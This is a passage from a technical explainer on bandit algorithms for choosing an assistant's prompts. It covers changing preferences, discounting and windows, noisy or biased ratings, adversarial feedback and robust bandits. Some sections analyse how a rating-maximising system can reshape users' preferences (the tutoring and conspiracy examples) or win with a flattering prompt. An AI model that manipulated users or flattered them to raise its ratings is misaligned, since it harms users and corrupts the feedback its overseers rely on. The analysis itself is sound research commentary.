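The remaining condition, on the reference model, matters most for retraining. Greedy learning can only raise the frequency of answers the reference model already produces. If an excellent answer appears once in 10,000 attempts, a policy with $\eta=5$ can give it at most 1.5 percent of the time, and with $\eta=1$ at most 0.03 percent. The learner has no direct evidence of the answer's quality until it appears in a comparison. A controller with six prompts doesn't have this problem, because its developer can give every prompt a sixth of the reference probability. The drawback of this exploration is that the policy keeps showing the weaker prompts.

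## When users' preferences change over time

The guarantees so far assume that each prompt's average rating stays fixed. If that average changes, the feedback is non-stationary. This can happen because a user's taste shifts, the provider updates the language model, or the agent's behaviour changes what the user wants. Standard Thompson sampling adapts slowly in all three cases because it gives a rating from last year the same weight as one from today.

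Suppose prompt A has earned 160 thumbs up in 200 showings and then drops from 80 to 30 percent approval, while prompt B stays at 60 percent. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the learner goes on showing A and that feedback always equals its average. After $n$ more rounds, A's estimated approval rate is

$$\frac{160+0.3n}{200+n},$$

which falls below 0.6 only after about 133 rounds. By then the company has lost about 40 approvals. The delay grows with the length of the record, so with 1,600 approvals in 2,000 showings it would be about 1,333 rounds. In practice the random draws spread the switch out, with some showings of B before that point and some of A after it.

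The learner is even slower to detect an improvement in a prompt it rarely uses. If A still pleases 80 percent of customers and B has 60 approvals in 100 showings, B's draw beats A's only about once in 5,000 rounds. B's approval rate could therefore rise to 95 percent without B being used for thousands of conversations.

This slowness comes with Thompson sampling's low regret in a stable setting. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that no rule with logarithmic regret when averages are fixed can achieve regret of a smaller order than $T/\ln T$ once they can change. Such a rule shows a worse prompt only about $\ln T$ times in $T$ rounds, so an improvement in that prompt can go unnoticed for a long time. With 10,000 conversations, the gaps between showings are roughly 1,100 conversations long. Kaufmann and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling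 has logarithmic regret when averages are fixed, so the limit applies to it.

### Discounts, windows and change detectors

*Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Qi, Wang and Zhu, 2023) presents an algorithm that gives older ratings less weight. For each prompt, it stores a discounted count $N$ and a discounted sum of ratings. With a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, each round runs as follows.

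1. For every prompt, draw a number from a normal distribution whose mean is the discounted sum divided by $N$ and whose standard deviation is $1/\sqrt N$, up to a cap.
2. Show the prompt with the highest draw and observe the rating $r$.
3. Multiply every prompt's count and sum by $\gamma$.
4. Add 1 to the count of the prompt shown, and $r$ to its sum.

With $\gamma=0.98$, a rating loses half its weight in 34 rounds. If the learner shows a prompt every round, the prompt's discounted count levels off at about $1/(1-0.98)=50$, however long its record. In the example, A's estimated approval $n$ rounds after the drop is $0.3+0.5\times0.98^n$, which falls below 0.6 after about 26 rounds instead of 133. This figure assumes the discount was already running before the drop. If the company kept all 200 old ratings at full weight and introduced the discount only when A got worse, the switch would take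 about 65 rounds.

Discounting also leads the learner to try neglected prompts again. Step 3 shrinks a prompt's count and sum by the same factor, so if the learner stops showing a prompt, its average stays the same while its uncertainty grows. If B has a count of 10 and the learner doesn't show it for 100 rounds, the count falls to 1.3 and the standard deviation rises from 0.32 to 0.87. The cap prevents the uncertainty from growing so large that B's average no longer matters. The chooser in *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* uses a forgetting factor of this kind.

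A sliding window cuts off old feedback more sharply. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*, analyse a version of the standard algorithm that draws from Beta distributions based only on the thumbs up and thumbs down from the last $\tau$ rounds. With a window of 50 rounds, A's average would fall below B's after just over 20 rounds.

The main difficulty is choosing the length of the window. Write $M$ for the number of stable periods in $T$ rounds and $\Delta$ for the smallest gap between the best prompt and another. The expected number of times that the learner shows a given prompt while it is not the best is at most of order

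$$M\tau+\frac{T\ln\tau}{\Delta^2\tau}.$$

The first term covers the $\tau$ rounds after each change, when the window mixes old and new ratings and a good choice isn't guaranteed, so a shorter window reduces it. The second term comes from relearning the same facts in every window, so a longer window reduces it. Balancing the two gives a window length proportional to $\sqrt{T\ln T/M}$.

Fiandri and colleagues tested this in simulations with ten arms and 50,000 rounds, in which the best arm changed three times. Standard Thompson sampling did best before the first change because it used its whole history, but it fell behind as changes accumulated. The sliding-window version, with a window of about 2,900 rounds, took the lead soon after the first change. A window of about nine rounds did much worse because it was too short to include a rating for every arm.

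A learner can also keep its whole record of feedback until there is evidence that preferences have changed. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (Mellor and Shapiro, 2013) does this with a probability distribution over the time since the last change.

1. For each possible time since the last change, keep separate counts of the ratings received since then.
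2. Draw one of these times from its posterior, then draw a success probability for each prompt from the matching counts, and show the prompt with the highest draw.
3. When the rating arrives, give more weight to the times whose counts predicted it well, and set aside a small probability that a change has just occurred.

Suppose A gets 6 thumbs up in the 20 rounds after its drop. If A's approval rate changed to some unknown value just before these ratings, they are about 7,200 times as probable as they would be if its old record still applied. For a learner that expects one change per 1,000 rounds, the odds are then about 7 to 1 that A changed at that point. The learner will mostly use a posterior with a mean of 32 percent, whereas a standard learner would still estimate A's approval at 75 percent. Small changes are much harder to detect. If A dropped only to 75 percent and feedback matched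 that rate, the same calculation would never favour a change, however many ratings arrived, because 160 thumbs up in 200 showings are also compatible with a true rate of 75 percent.

In one version of Mellor and Shapiro's algorithm, all arms change together, which suits an update to the underlying model, and in another, each arm changes separately. They also cover the case where the learner must infer the rate of change. On news click and foreign exchange data, their method did better than the other bandit algorithms they tried.

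Fiandri et al. and Qi et al. also list regret bounds for other methods, including CUSUM-UCB and AdSwitch, which detect changes, and Rexp3, which restarts on a schedule. Regret here compares the learner with the best arm in each round, and $V$ is the total amount by which average ratings change over the period.

| Method | Regret, up to constants | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted Thompson sampling | $\sqrt{MT}\,\ln^2T$ | $M$ and $T$ |
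| Sliding-window Thompson sampling | $\sqrt{MT\ln T}$ | $M$ and $T$ |
| CUSUM-UCB | $\sqrt{MT\ln(T/M)}$ | A minimum size for each change |
| AdSwitch | $\sqrt{MT}$, times logarithms | Neither $M$ nor the size of changes |
| Rexp3 | $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $V$ |

For discounted Thompson sampling, Qi and colleagues recommend $\gamma=1-\sqrt{M/T}$, which gives the example's 0.98 for 10,000 conversations and four stable periods. But the $\sqrt{MT}\,\ln^2T$ term in the regret bound is about 17,000, more than the number of conversations, and the constant in the theorem includes $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. The bounds are therefore useful for choosing a discount or a window, but not for predicting a product's regret. A company also rarely knows in advance how often its users' preferences will change.

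Some preferences change on a regular schedule. In *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations*, Shen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) point to location data in which people visit offices and coffee shops on weekday mornings and bars at night. They warn that change detectors can perform erratically on such patterns. A detector would discard its evidence every evening and start again every morning. Shen and colleagues instead divide the week into 35 periods and give the learner the period as context. An assistant could use the same method to learn that a user wants short answers at work and longer ones at night. But it would need to share evidence across periods, since few users provide enough ratings for 35 separate estimates.

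### What forgetting costs when nothing changes

A learner that forgets old feedback never stops exploring. If two prompts please 70 and 60 percent of customers and these rates stay the same, the leading term of regret for standard Thompson sampling is about 51 lost approvals over 100,000 conversations. If the learner had to start again every 1,000 conversations, the leading term would be about 31 lost approvals each time, or 3,100 in total. This is only a rough guide to the regret from a window of that length, but it explains why regret grows in proportion to $T$ for any fixed window.

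A learner that uses only recent ratings also has trouble detecting small differences. With a window of 50 ratings, split evenly between these two prompts, the estimate of the 10-percentage-point gap has a standard error of 13 points. The learner would keep switching between the prompts because of noise, however long the product ran. An assistant that learns separately from each user may receive only 50 ratings in several months, so discarding old ones would leave it with little evidence. Forgetting also doesn't correct a constant bias in the ratings, or any other error that stays the same over time, because new ratings contain the same error.

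### How closely a learner can follow

No learner can follow changes instantly, since it has to collect some ratings before it can notice one. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, measure how difficult this is by extending Russo and Van Roy's argument about information. They replace the entropy of the best arm with the entropy of the whole sequence of best arms $A^*_1,\dots,A^*_T$, divided by the number of rounds:

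$$\bar H=\frac{H(A^*_1,\dots,A^*_T)}{T}.$$

This entropy rate is low if the best arm rarely changes or changes predictably. For ratings between 0 and 1 and $K$ arms, Thompson sampling's average regret per conversation is at most $\sqrt{K\bar H/2}$. The proof has the same steps as before. For two prompts that swap places at random, the bound is as follows.

| Average time between changes | Entropy rate | Bound on approvals lost per conversation |
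|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations | 0.056 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 conversations | 0.0079 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 conversations | 0.0010 | 0.032 |

If the prompts' approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, choosing between them by coin toss loses an average of 0.1 approvals per conversation. The bound is therefore useful only if changes are at least about 1,000 conversations apart. Min and Russo also prove that no algorithm can do much better on some problems, where the loss per round is at least of order $\sqrt{K/\tau}$ if the best arm changes every $\tau$ rounds on average.

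The result applies to Thompson sampling with an exact posterior, which requires a correct model of how ratings change. Such a learner needs no separate rule for forgetting old ratings. If its model includes random drift in each prompt's average rating, its posterior widens a little in every round, and old ratings gradually count for less.

Only changes in which prompt is best count towards the entropy rate. If exam week lowers students' ratings of every tutoring persona by the same amount, the best persona stays the same. Min and Russo simulated two arms whose rewards had both shared variation and variation separate to each arm. Regret depended on how fast the separate variation changed and hardly at all on the shared variation, both for exact Thompson sampling and for sliding windows. Under the Bradley-Terry model, such shared shifts don't affect pairwise choices.

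When the best prompt changes too often to follow, Min and Russo suggest that the learner instead follow a sequence that keeps each prompt until it falls behind the best one by more than some tolerance. The learner chooses each prompt with the probability that this sequence would use it. The sequence changes less often than the best prompt and takes less information to follow, and the theory bounds how much worse the learner does than the sequence.

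### Learning only what will last

A learner that uses discounts, windows or change detectors estimates current averages better, but it explores as if everything it learns will remain useful. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) illustrates the problem with two coins that each pay one dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99 percent of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. Before each new toss of the second coin, there is a 99 percent chance that someone replaces it with a new one, which is again equally likely to be either type.

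One toss reveals everything about the second coin, but that information is almost always useless by the next toss. The best policy is to use only the first coin and earn 99 cents a round. Thompson sampling draws "always heads" for the second coin nearly half the time and then chooses that coin, so it earns at most 75 cents a round. If there are many such replaceable coins and only 1 percent of them land heads, it earns at most 2 cents a round. A prompt that comments on the day's news is a milder case, because its success today is a poor guide to its success tomorrow.

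Liu and colleagues propose predictive sampling, which changes what the learner draws.

1. Draw a plausible sequence of all future ratings for every arm, starting from the next round.
2. Work out what each arm's expected rating would be in the present round if that future were the true one.
3. Choose the arm with the highest expected rating, observe the result and update.

If an arm's average is stable, a long run of future ratings would reveal it, so step 2 returns a value that varies as much as an ordinary Thompson draw. When no arm's average changes, predictive sampling therefore behaves exactly like Thompson sampling. If an arm's average is about to change, future ratings contain little information about the current one, and the value stays near the current estimate. In the coin example, the second coin's value always lies between 0.245 and 0.755, so the learner always picks the first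 coin, whose value is 0.99.

In Liu and colleagues' simulations, it outperformed Thompson sampling in every changing environment they examined. But those learners had a model of how fast each arm changed, which a company would have to estimate from past prompts. A wrong estimate could lead the learner to neglect a prompt whose appeal lasts. Exact calculation is practical for some simple models with normally distributed ratings, and Liu and colleagues use a Laplace approximation for logistic models.

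### When the provider updates the model

The cause of a change determines which evidence is out of date. If one user's taste shifts, other users' ratings are still valid. If the provider updates the language model, every user's ratings of every prompt may be out of date, even though their tastes haven't changed. The company can then pool ratings to detect the change quickly, because a large product collects in minutes the twenty ratings that a single user would take weeks to provide.

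*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tested adaptation to such changes with a controller that sends each request to one of three language models while keeping the average cost below a ceiling. The controller estimates answer quality from features of the request and multiplies the weight of old evidence by 0.997 per request, which gives it a memory of about 333 requests. The test had three phases of 608 requests each and was run with 20 random seeds.

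In one experiment, the quality score of the mid-priced model, Mistral-Large, fell by about 18 percent in the second phase while its price stayed the same. With a moderate budget, the controller reduced that model's share of requests from 71 to 50 percent. After the model recovered, its share rose only to 54 percent, and the average score reached 97.5 percent of its original level. The controller detected the recovery slowly, partly because it was sending the model fewer requests.

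A second experiment cut the price of Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most expensive model, to almost nothing during the middle phase. The controller used it more, and under the tightest budget this raised the average score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the old price returned, spending went back to within about 4 percent of the ceiling, while a version with the same forgetting but no budget control spent 5.5 times the ceiling. Forgetting makes the controller less certain about models it hasn't used recently, so it tries them again, which can be expensive.

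Tuning only for stable conditions would have led Taberner-Miller to use no forgetting. The forgetting factor of 0.997 lowered performance in those conditions by only about 0.08 percent, much less than the rough calculation for two similar prompts suggests. But the scores came from a language model judge and were fixed in advance, so they had none of the noise of thumbs up and thumbs down. The controller also started with evidence from thousands of earlier requests. With noisy ratings from people, the same factor would probably lower performance more.

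ParetoBandit uses a UCB rule, not Thompson sampling. Taberner-Miller chose it because a deterministic score interacts more predictably with the cost penalty. The experiments therefore support discounting old feedback, but they do not show how well discounted Thompson sampling would perform in UCB's place.

### When the agent changes the user

All the bounds in this section assume that the learner's choices don't affect how ratings change, but an assistant that talks to someone every day may well affect how that person's ratings change. Suppose a tutor can either set exercises or give answers directly. A student initially approves of 70 percent of sessions with exercises and 50 percent of those with direct answers. After 20 sessions of direct answers, the student gets used to them, and the approval rates become 30 percent for exercises and 90 percent for direct answers. The two policies then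 compare as follows over 100 sessions.

| Measure | Always direct answers | Always exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Regret by the student's initial taste | 20 | 0 |
| Regret by the later taste | 0 | 60 |
| Regret by the taste of the moment | 4 | 0 |
| Total thumbs up | 82 | 70 |

Direct answers are better when judged by the student's later preferences or by total thumbs up, while exercises are better when judged by the student's initial preferences or by their preferences at each moment. The best prompt therefore depends on which preferences are used to judge it, so there is no single standard for measuring regret, and a learning algorithm that adapts faster cannot solve this problem.

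*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every taste the user could come to have. In the paper's main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially values this at −100, but at +100 per step once he believes them. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will lead him to believe them whenever it plans for more than two steps.

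They point out that changing the story can change people's intuitions about such an example while the mathematics stays the same. If the two prompts in the tutoring example swapped places, the same numbers would describe a student who at first prefers direct answers and learns to enjoy exercises, which most people would call education. A learning algorithm cannot tell from the ratings alone which of the two changes is welcome.

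An ordinary bandit algorithm does not plan to change users' preferences, because it treats each conversation separately. In the tutoring example, direct answers earn more approvals than exercises only when counted over more than 40 sessions, so an algorithm that looks one session ahead would initially favour exercises. But it could still change the student's preference by accident if exploration produced enough direct answers. An algorithm that heavily discounts old feedback would then quickly adapt to the new preference and reinforce it.

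Looking only one step ahead can also encourage harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks now but later makes users trust the recommendations less. A short-sighted system keeps choosing clickbait because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust. A longer horizon would include that loss, but it would also give the system time to benefit from changing users' tastes, as it does with Bob.

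Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what a system should aim for and find a serious weakness in each.

| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The user at the start | Can prevent a legitimate change of mind |
| The user as they would have developed without the system | Gives up improvements beyond that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
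| The user at each moment, with any influence forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The user now, ignoring all later effects | Permits clickbait |
| One version of the user that someone has declared correct | Requires a contestable choice, and can still lead the user away from that version |
| Every possible version, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | May permit only inaction |

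They conclude that there may be no simple solution, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without having settled the question. A Thompson sampling controller gets its ratings from the user at each moment, which is the first definition in the table. Its developer can limit the harm by leaving out prompts that work by changing what users want, but must identify these prompts without relying on the ratings.

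## When feedback is noisy, biased or wrongly modelled

Even when preferences stay the same, ratings can be wrong, and so can the learner's model of them. Some of these errors only slow learning, but others lead the learner to the wrong prompt and make it more confident in that prompt as ratings accumulate.

Suppose users press the wrong button a quarter of the time, at random. If a prompt really pleases a share $p$ of them, its observed approval rate is

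$$0.75\,p+0.25\,(1-p)=0.25+0.5\,p.$$

If 25 percent of ratings are flipped at random, two prompts with true approval rates of 70 and 60 percent have observed rates of 60 and 55 percent. The gap halves, so the learner needs about four times as many ratings to detect it. Over 10,000 conversations, the leading term of the Lai-Robbins bound for these two prompts rises from 41 lost approvals to 179. But the better prompt still has the higher observed rate, so the learner eventually finds it. The same is true for any error rate below one half, provided the error rate is equal for all prompts.

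A learner can allow for such slips in its likelihood. If a slip reverses the user's choice with probability $q$, the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(g)$ for a utility gap $g$ becomes $q+(1-2q)\,\sigma(g)$. Suppose answer A is either 5 units better than answer B or equally good, and the user picks B. In the ordinary model, this choice multiplies the odds that the answers are equally good by 75. With $q=0.25$, it multiplies them by only 2. Correct choices also count for less, since a choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by 1.5 instead of 2.

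Errors that favour one prompt are worse. Suppose prompt A has a true value of 0.60 per conversation and prompt B 0.55, but B flatters its users, which adds 0.10 to its average rating. The ratings then average 0.60 for A and 0.65 for B, so the learner settles on B and loses 0.05 of true value in every conversation from then on. After 100 typical ratings of each prompt, it gives B a 77 percent chance of being better, and after 1,000 of each, 99 percent. Choosing between the prompts at random, with equal probability, would lose only 0.025 per conversation on average. The learner's average regret per conversation still tends to zero when it is calculated from the ratings, because B is the higher-rated prompt.

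Flattery makes the learner end up with B only if it raises B's rating by more than the true gap. If it added 0.04, the learner would still end up with A, but the remaining gap of 0.01 would take about 25 times as many ratings to detect. The company could subtract the bias, but it would have to measure it without relying on the ratings, for example by checking whether users' problems were solved. Real ratings contain biases of this kind.

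### Wrong priors and wrong models

A wrong prior usually does only temporary harm because ratings eventually outweigh it, but this can take a long time if the prior is too confident. Suppose a new prompt that pleases 80 percent of users competes with one known to please 60 percent, and the company's prior for the new prompt has a mean of 30 percent. With a Beta(3,7) prior, the learner at first tries the new prompt in about one in 40 conversations. With a Beta(30,70) prior, which has the same mean, the chance of trying it in a given conversation is initially less than one in a billion.

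Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study learners that have little time to recover, such as a news site that can make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. They measure the error in the prior by the total variation distance $\varepsilon$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and the assumed prior give to any event. If average ratings lie between 0 and 1, then over $H$ rounds Thompson sampling with the wrong prior loses at most

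$$2H^2\varepsilon$$

compared with Thompson sampling with the right one. The proof first shows that the wrong prior changes each choice with probability at most $2\varepsilon$ on average. The whole sequence of choices therefore differs with probability at most $2H\varepsilon$, and a different sequence can lose at most $H$.

This bound is useful only for very small errors. The distance between a flat prior and a Beta(2,2) prior is 0.19, even though they seem similar. If the company uses one when the other is correct, even for a single prompt, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss from the third conversation on. The bound guarantees a loss of at most one approval over 50 conversations only if $\varepsilon$ is 0.0002 or less. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the bound cannot be much improved in general, because the loss is about $H^2\varepsilon/2$ in some cases with many more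 arms than rounds. A rule that acts on the best of $n$ posterior draws, which is one way to explore more, can be $n$ times as sensitive to the prior.

A company can reduce the error from a wrong prior by learning the prior from earlier users. In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, the learner chose among six arms ten times for each user, who rated each choice. The arms formed two groups of three similar arms. A learner that estimated only each arm's average rating across users soon did better than one with a wrong prior, but its performance levelled off well below that of a learner with the correct prior. A learner that also estimated how the arms' ratings varied together did almost as well as the one with the correct prior, but only after exploring on 5,000 users, who got worse choices as a result.

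If the model has the wrong form, Thompson sampling may never collect the ratings that would reveal the error. Suppose an agent can be concise, can check its understanding first, or can do neither, and these behaviours please 50, 50 and 60 percent of users. After 300 ratings of each, the company adds a fourth behaviour, doing both, which pleases 90 percent. An additive linear model predicts $0.5+0.5-0.6=0.4$ for it. Linear Thompson sampling then has about a 0.2 percent chance of choosing it next, and this chance falls as ratings of the 60 percent behaviour accumulate. With separate counts for each behaviour and a flat prior, the chance would be about 40 percent.

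### Approximate posteriors

Even if the prior and the model are right, the learner may draw from a poor approximation of the posterior. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) illustrates this with two arms whose average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and a prior that wrongly favours the second. One learner multiplied the posterior's standard deviation by 4.5 before each draw, and another multiplied it by 0.3. Over 100 rounds, averaged across 1,000 runs, both had higher regret than exact Thompson sampling. The learner with the wide posterior explored too much, while the one with the narrow posterior mostly kept choosing the second arm and so collected little evidence that the first was better.

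They also prove that, however small the approximation error, regret can grow in proportion to $T$ if the error does not shrink over time. The Kullback-Leibler divergence can measure this error in two directions, and each allows a different mistake. Let $\Pi$ be the exact posterior probabilities that each prompt is best, and $Q$ the probabilities that the learner chooses each one.

- Suppose the posterior is certain that A is best, but the learner still shows B 10 percent of the time. Then $D(\Pi,Q)=-\ln 0.9\approx0.105$. A learner that keeps this error below 0.11 can therefore go on showing B in a tenth of conversations for ever.
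- Suppose the posterior wrongly gives B a 90 percent chance of being best, and the learner always shows B. Then $D(Q,\Pi)$ is also 0.105. If ratings of B contain no information about which prompt is better, the posterior never changes and the learner never tries A.

Phan and colleagues give a simple fix for errors measured by $D(Q,\Pi)$, which the common method of variational inference is designed to minimise. The learner picks an arm at random with a probability that shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that every arm keeps getting tried, for example $1/t$ in round $t$. The average regret per round then tends to zero, even if the approximation is poor. Over 10,000 conversations this adds only about ten random choices, so the guarantee mainly concerns the very long run. The fix does not work for errors measured by $D(\Pi,Q)$, because in that case the learner keeps showing B even though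 the posterior is already right.

Another approximation is to keep several models and pick one at random for each choice, as Dwaracherla and colleagues do with ten networks. If a prompt never scores highest under any of the models, the learner never tries it. Phan and colleagues show that their repair applies to this method for separate arms when the number of models grows with $\ln T$. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) extends the analysis to linear models, and its results hold for any approximation that meets its accuracy condition.

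### Rare but very large losses

Thompson sampling can have low regret on average but very high regret in occasional runs. In the earlier example, where one prompt pleases 70 percent of users and its rival is known to please 60 percent, the better prompt's first eight ratings are all thumbs down for about one company in 15,000. Thompson sampling then takes about 3,800 conversations on average to show that prompt again, which loses about 380 approvals. Each further thumbs down has a 30 percent chance and makes the average wait 2.5 times as long, so the probability of losing more than $x$ approvals falls roughly like $x^{-1.31}$, where the exponent is $\ln 0.3/\ln 2.5$.

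Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that such runs are unavoidable for any algorithm that reaches the Lai-Robbins bound, including Thompson sampling. If ratings are normally distributed, the probability that regret exceeds $x$ falls only about as fast as $1/x$, even when the model is correct. The usual cause is early bad luck for the best arm. A worse arm would need a very long run of good luck to do the same damage, because the learner keeps showing it and gathering evidence. With thumbs up and thumbs down, extreme losses are somewhat rarer. The exponent of $x$ is again −1.31 for the 70 and 60 percent prompts, and it approaches −1 as the prompts become more alike.

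*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) shows that the $1/x$ rate does not hold in general for ratings on a bounded scale. For ratings with a fixed number of possible values, such as one to five stars, it gives the exact exponent for a UCB rule.

If the exponent rises above −1, large losses are common enough that average regret grows like a power of $T$ instead of $\ln T$. A small modelling error can push it above −1. Fan and Glynn consider ratings that come in streaks, as they might if the same users rated several conversations in the same mood. If the best prompt pleases 80 percent of users and the next best 70 percent, the exponent is −1.34 when ratings are independent. It rises to −0.58 if a thumbs down for the best prompt has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, instead of 20 percent, even though the overall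 approval rates are unchanged. Average regret then grows roughly like $T^{0.42}$, so ten times as many conversations lead to about 2.6 times the regret.

These figures are for a UCB rule designed for independent ratings, but Fan and Glynn also have a result for Thompson sampling with normally distributed ratings. If the true noise variance is twice the assumed value, the exponent is −0.5 and average regret grows at least about as fast as $\sqrt T$.

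Fan and Glynn's remedy is to increase the exploration of a UCB rule by a factor of $1+b$, which multiplies the exponent by the same factor. With $b=1$, the exponent for the 70 and 60 percent prompts becomes −2.63, and the leading term of regret over 10,000 conversations doubles from 41 to 82 lost approvals. For normally distributed ratings, the rule can then tolerate twice the assumed noise variance. In the example with streaks, bringing the exponent back to −1 would take at least 1.7 times the usual exploration. Fan and Glynn also prove that no algorithm can get this protection across all problems with lower average regret.

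Thompson sampling can explore more by using a wider posterior, for example by counting each thumbs-up or thumbs-down as half a rating. Fan and Glynn prove their guarantee only for UCB, but a wider posterior should also make Thompson sampling return sooner to a prompt that got poor ratings by chance. It does not correct for flattery, though, and only makes the learner take longer to settle on the flattering prompt.

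### Deliberately false choices

Someone trying to mislead the learner can do more damage with fewer errors than random mistakes would. Suppose users prefer answer A to answer B in 550 of 1,000 comparisons. If 250 of these choices are reversed at random, A still wins about 525. But a competitor who can choose which ones to reverse can put B ahead by changing only 51 of A's wins.

*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives a regret bound for this situation when one arm beats all the others and the total corruption is at most $C$. Regret grows more slowly than $T$ as long as $C$ does. The guarantee therefore covers a single campaign of 500 false votes, but not a competitor who falsifies 1 percent of all comparisons indefinitely.

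*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) deals with false choices when the learner estimates utilities from features. Its method gives a choice less weight when the learner is more uncertain about that pair of answers, because such choices influence the estimates most and false ones can do the most harm. The paper proves a matching lower bound, so no method can do much better in the worst case. The method works whether or not the learner knows how many choices are false. However, it also discounts honest choices between unfamiliar answers, which are the most informative.

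Some products learn from purchases or time spent instead of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and a few extreme values can distort the average even when no one is acting maliciously. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for linear models that withstands both deliberate corruption and noise with infinite variance. None of these three defences uses Thompson sampling.

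### Feedback that arrives late or not at all

Users may answer a request for feedback hours later, or never. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies pairwise choices that arrive after a random delay, with a cut-off after $M$ rounds. The learner knows the probability $\rho$ that a choice arrives in time. It counts each arriving choice for the first answer as $1/\rho$ wins for that answer, and assigns the rest of the total to the second answer.

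Suppose users prefer the first answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, and half of the choices arrive. About 30 wins for the first answer come in and count double, which makes 60, and the remaining 40 go to the second answer. The estimate is therefore right on average. Choices that are still on their way temporarily count for the second answer too, which adds some bias. Wang and colleagues prove that regret for linear utilities is at most of order

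$$\frac{M}{\rho\,\kappa_\mu}\,d\sqrt T,$$

where $\kappa_\mu$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve. A longer cut-off can therefore worsen the bound even though more feedback arrives. If doubling $M$ from 50 to 100 rounds raises $\rho$ from 60 to 80 percent, then $M/\rho$ rises from 83 to 125.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 29 tasks in which the learner looked for the best of 500 prompts for a language model. A prompt's true value was its accuracy on 50 test questions. The method had lower regret than methods that ignored missing choices or filled them in with predictions. Its advantage over ignoring them is surprising. If arrival has nothing to do with preference, then in the example above 30 of the 50 choices that arrive favour the first answer, which is also 60 percent. The standard error of this simple estimate is about 7 percentage points, compared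 with 9 for the weighted one. The advantage in the tests must therefore come from something other than a more accurate correction for missing choices. The method picks the first answer greedily and the second with a UCB rule, so the tests don't show how Thompson sampling would handle the same delays.

Missing feedback is more harmful if it depends on what users thought. If 80 percent of satisfied users leave a rating but only 40 percent of dissatisfied ones do, prompts that please 70 and 60 percent of users appear to please 82 and 75 percent, still in the right order. But the difference in rating rates may occur only with the worse prompt, perhaps because its long answers drive dissatisfied users away before they can rate them. That prompt then appears to please 75 percent, compared with 70 percent for the better one, and the learner settles on it. Using a single arrival probability for all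 prompts cannot correct this error.

### Robust bandits

Each of these remedies is for a particular kind of error. In a robust bandit, the learner instead assumes only that the outcomes of each arm come from some distribution within a set. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define it as a game. A hypothesis $h$ gives every arm $x$ a set $h(x)$ of possible distributions. One hypothesis is true, but the learner doesn't know which. In every round the learner picks an arm, and an adversary then picks any distribution from that arm's set. An arm's value is the average reward it guarantees in the worst case,

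$$v_h(x)=\min_{P\in h(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $y$ is the observed outcome and $r$ a known reward function. Regret compares the learner's total reward with $T$ times the highest guaranteed value under the true hypothesis.

Suppose unmodelled factors can move prompt A's approval rate anywhere between 50 and 80 percent, and prompt B's between 60 and 65 percent. B has the higher guaranteed value, 0.60, so a learner that always shows B has no regret by the framework's measure. If A's approval rate is always 80 percent, that learner still loses at least 0.15 approvals per conversation compared with showing A. Kosoy, in earlier work on the framework, describes this weaker notion of regret as the trade-off for making so few assumptions.

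Robust bandits do not solve the flattery problem either, because the reward must be a known function of what the learner observes. If B's ratings average 0.65 and the learner treats the rating as the reward, it will settle on B even though B is worth 0.55.

Earlier work had shown that a learner could achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ in a large class of robust bandits, but not whether it could do so in reasonable computing time. Kosoy and Pathak prove that it can in a linear case. The set of arms and the set of outcomes are each a ball, the reward is linear in both the arm and the outcome, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link an arm to its average outcome and meet a further geometric condition. Their algorithm repeats four steps.

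1. Give each arm a score: the lowest reward it could bring, after adding a bonus to outcomes that earlier evidence does not support. The bonus makes the learner optimistic where it knows little.
2. Play the arm with the highest score repeatedly, and keep a running average of its outcomes.
3. Stop once this average departs far enough from the earlier evidence.
4. Add the average to the evidence and calculate new scores.

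Each stop adds enough information that the number of stops grows only like $\ln T$. Total regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible. Kosoy and Pathak's first version had a bound of order $T^{2/3}$, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved to $\sqrt T$ using their notes.

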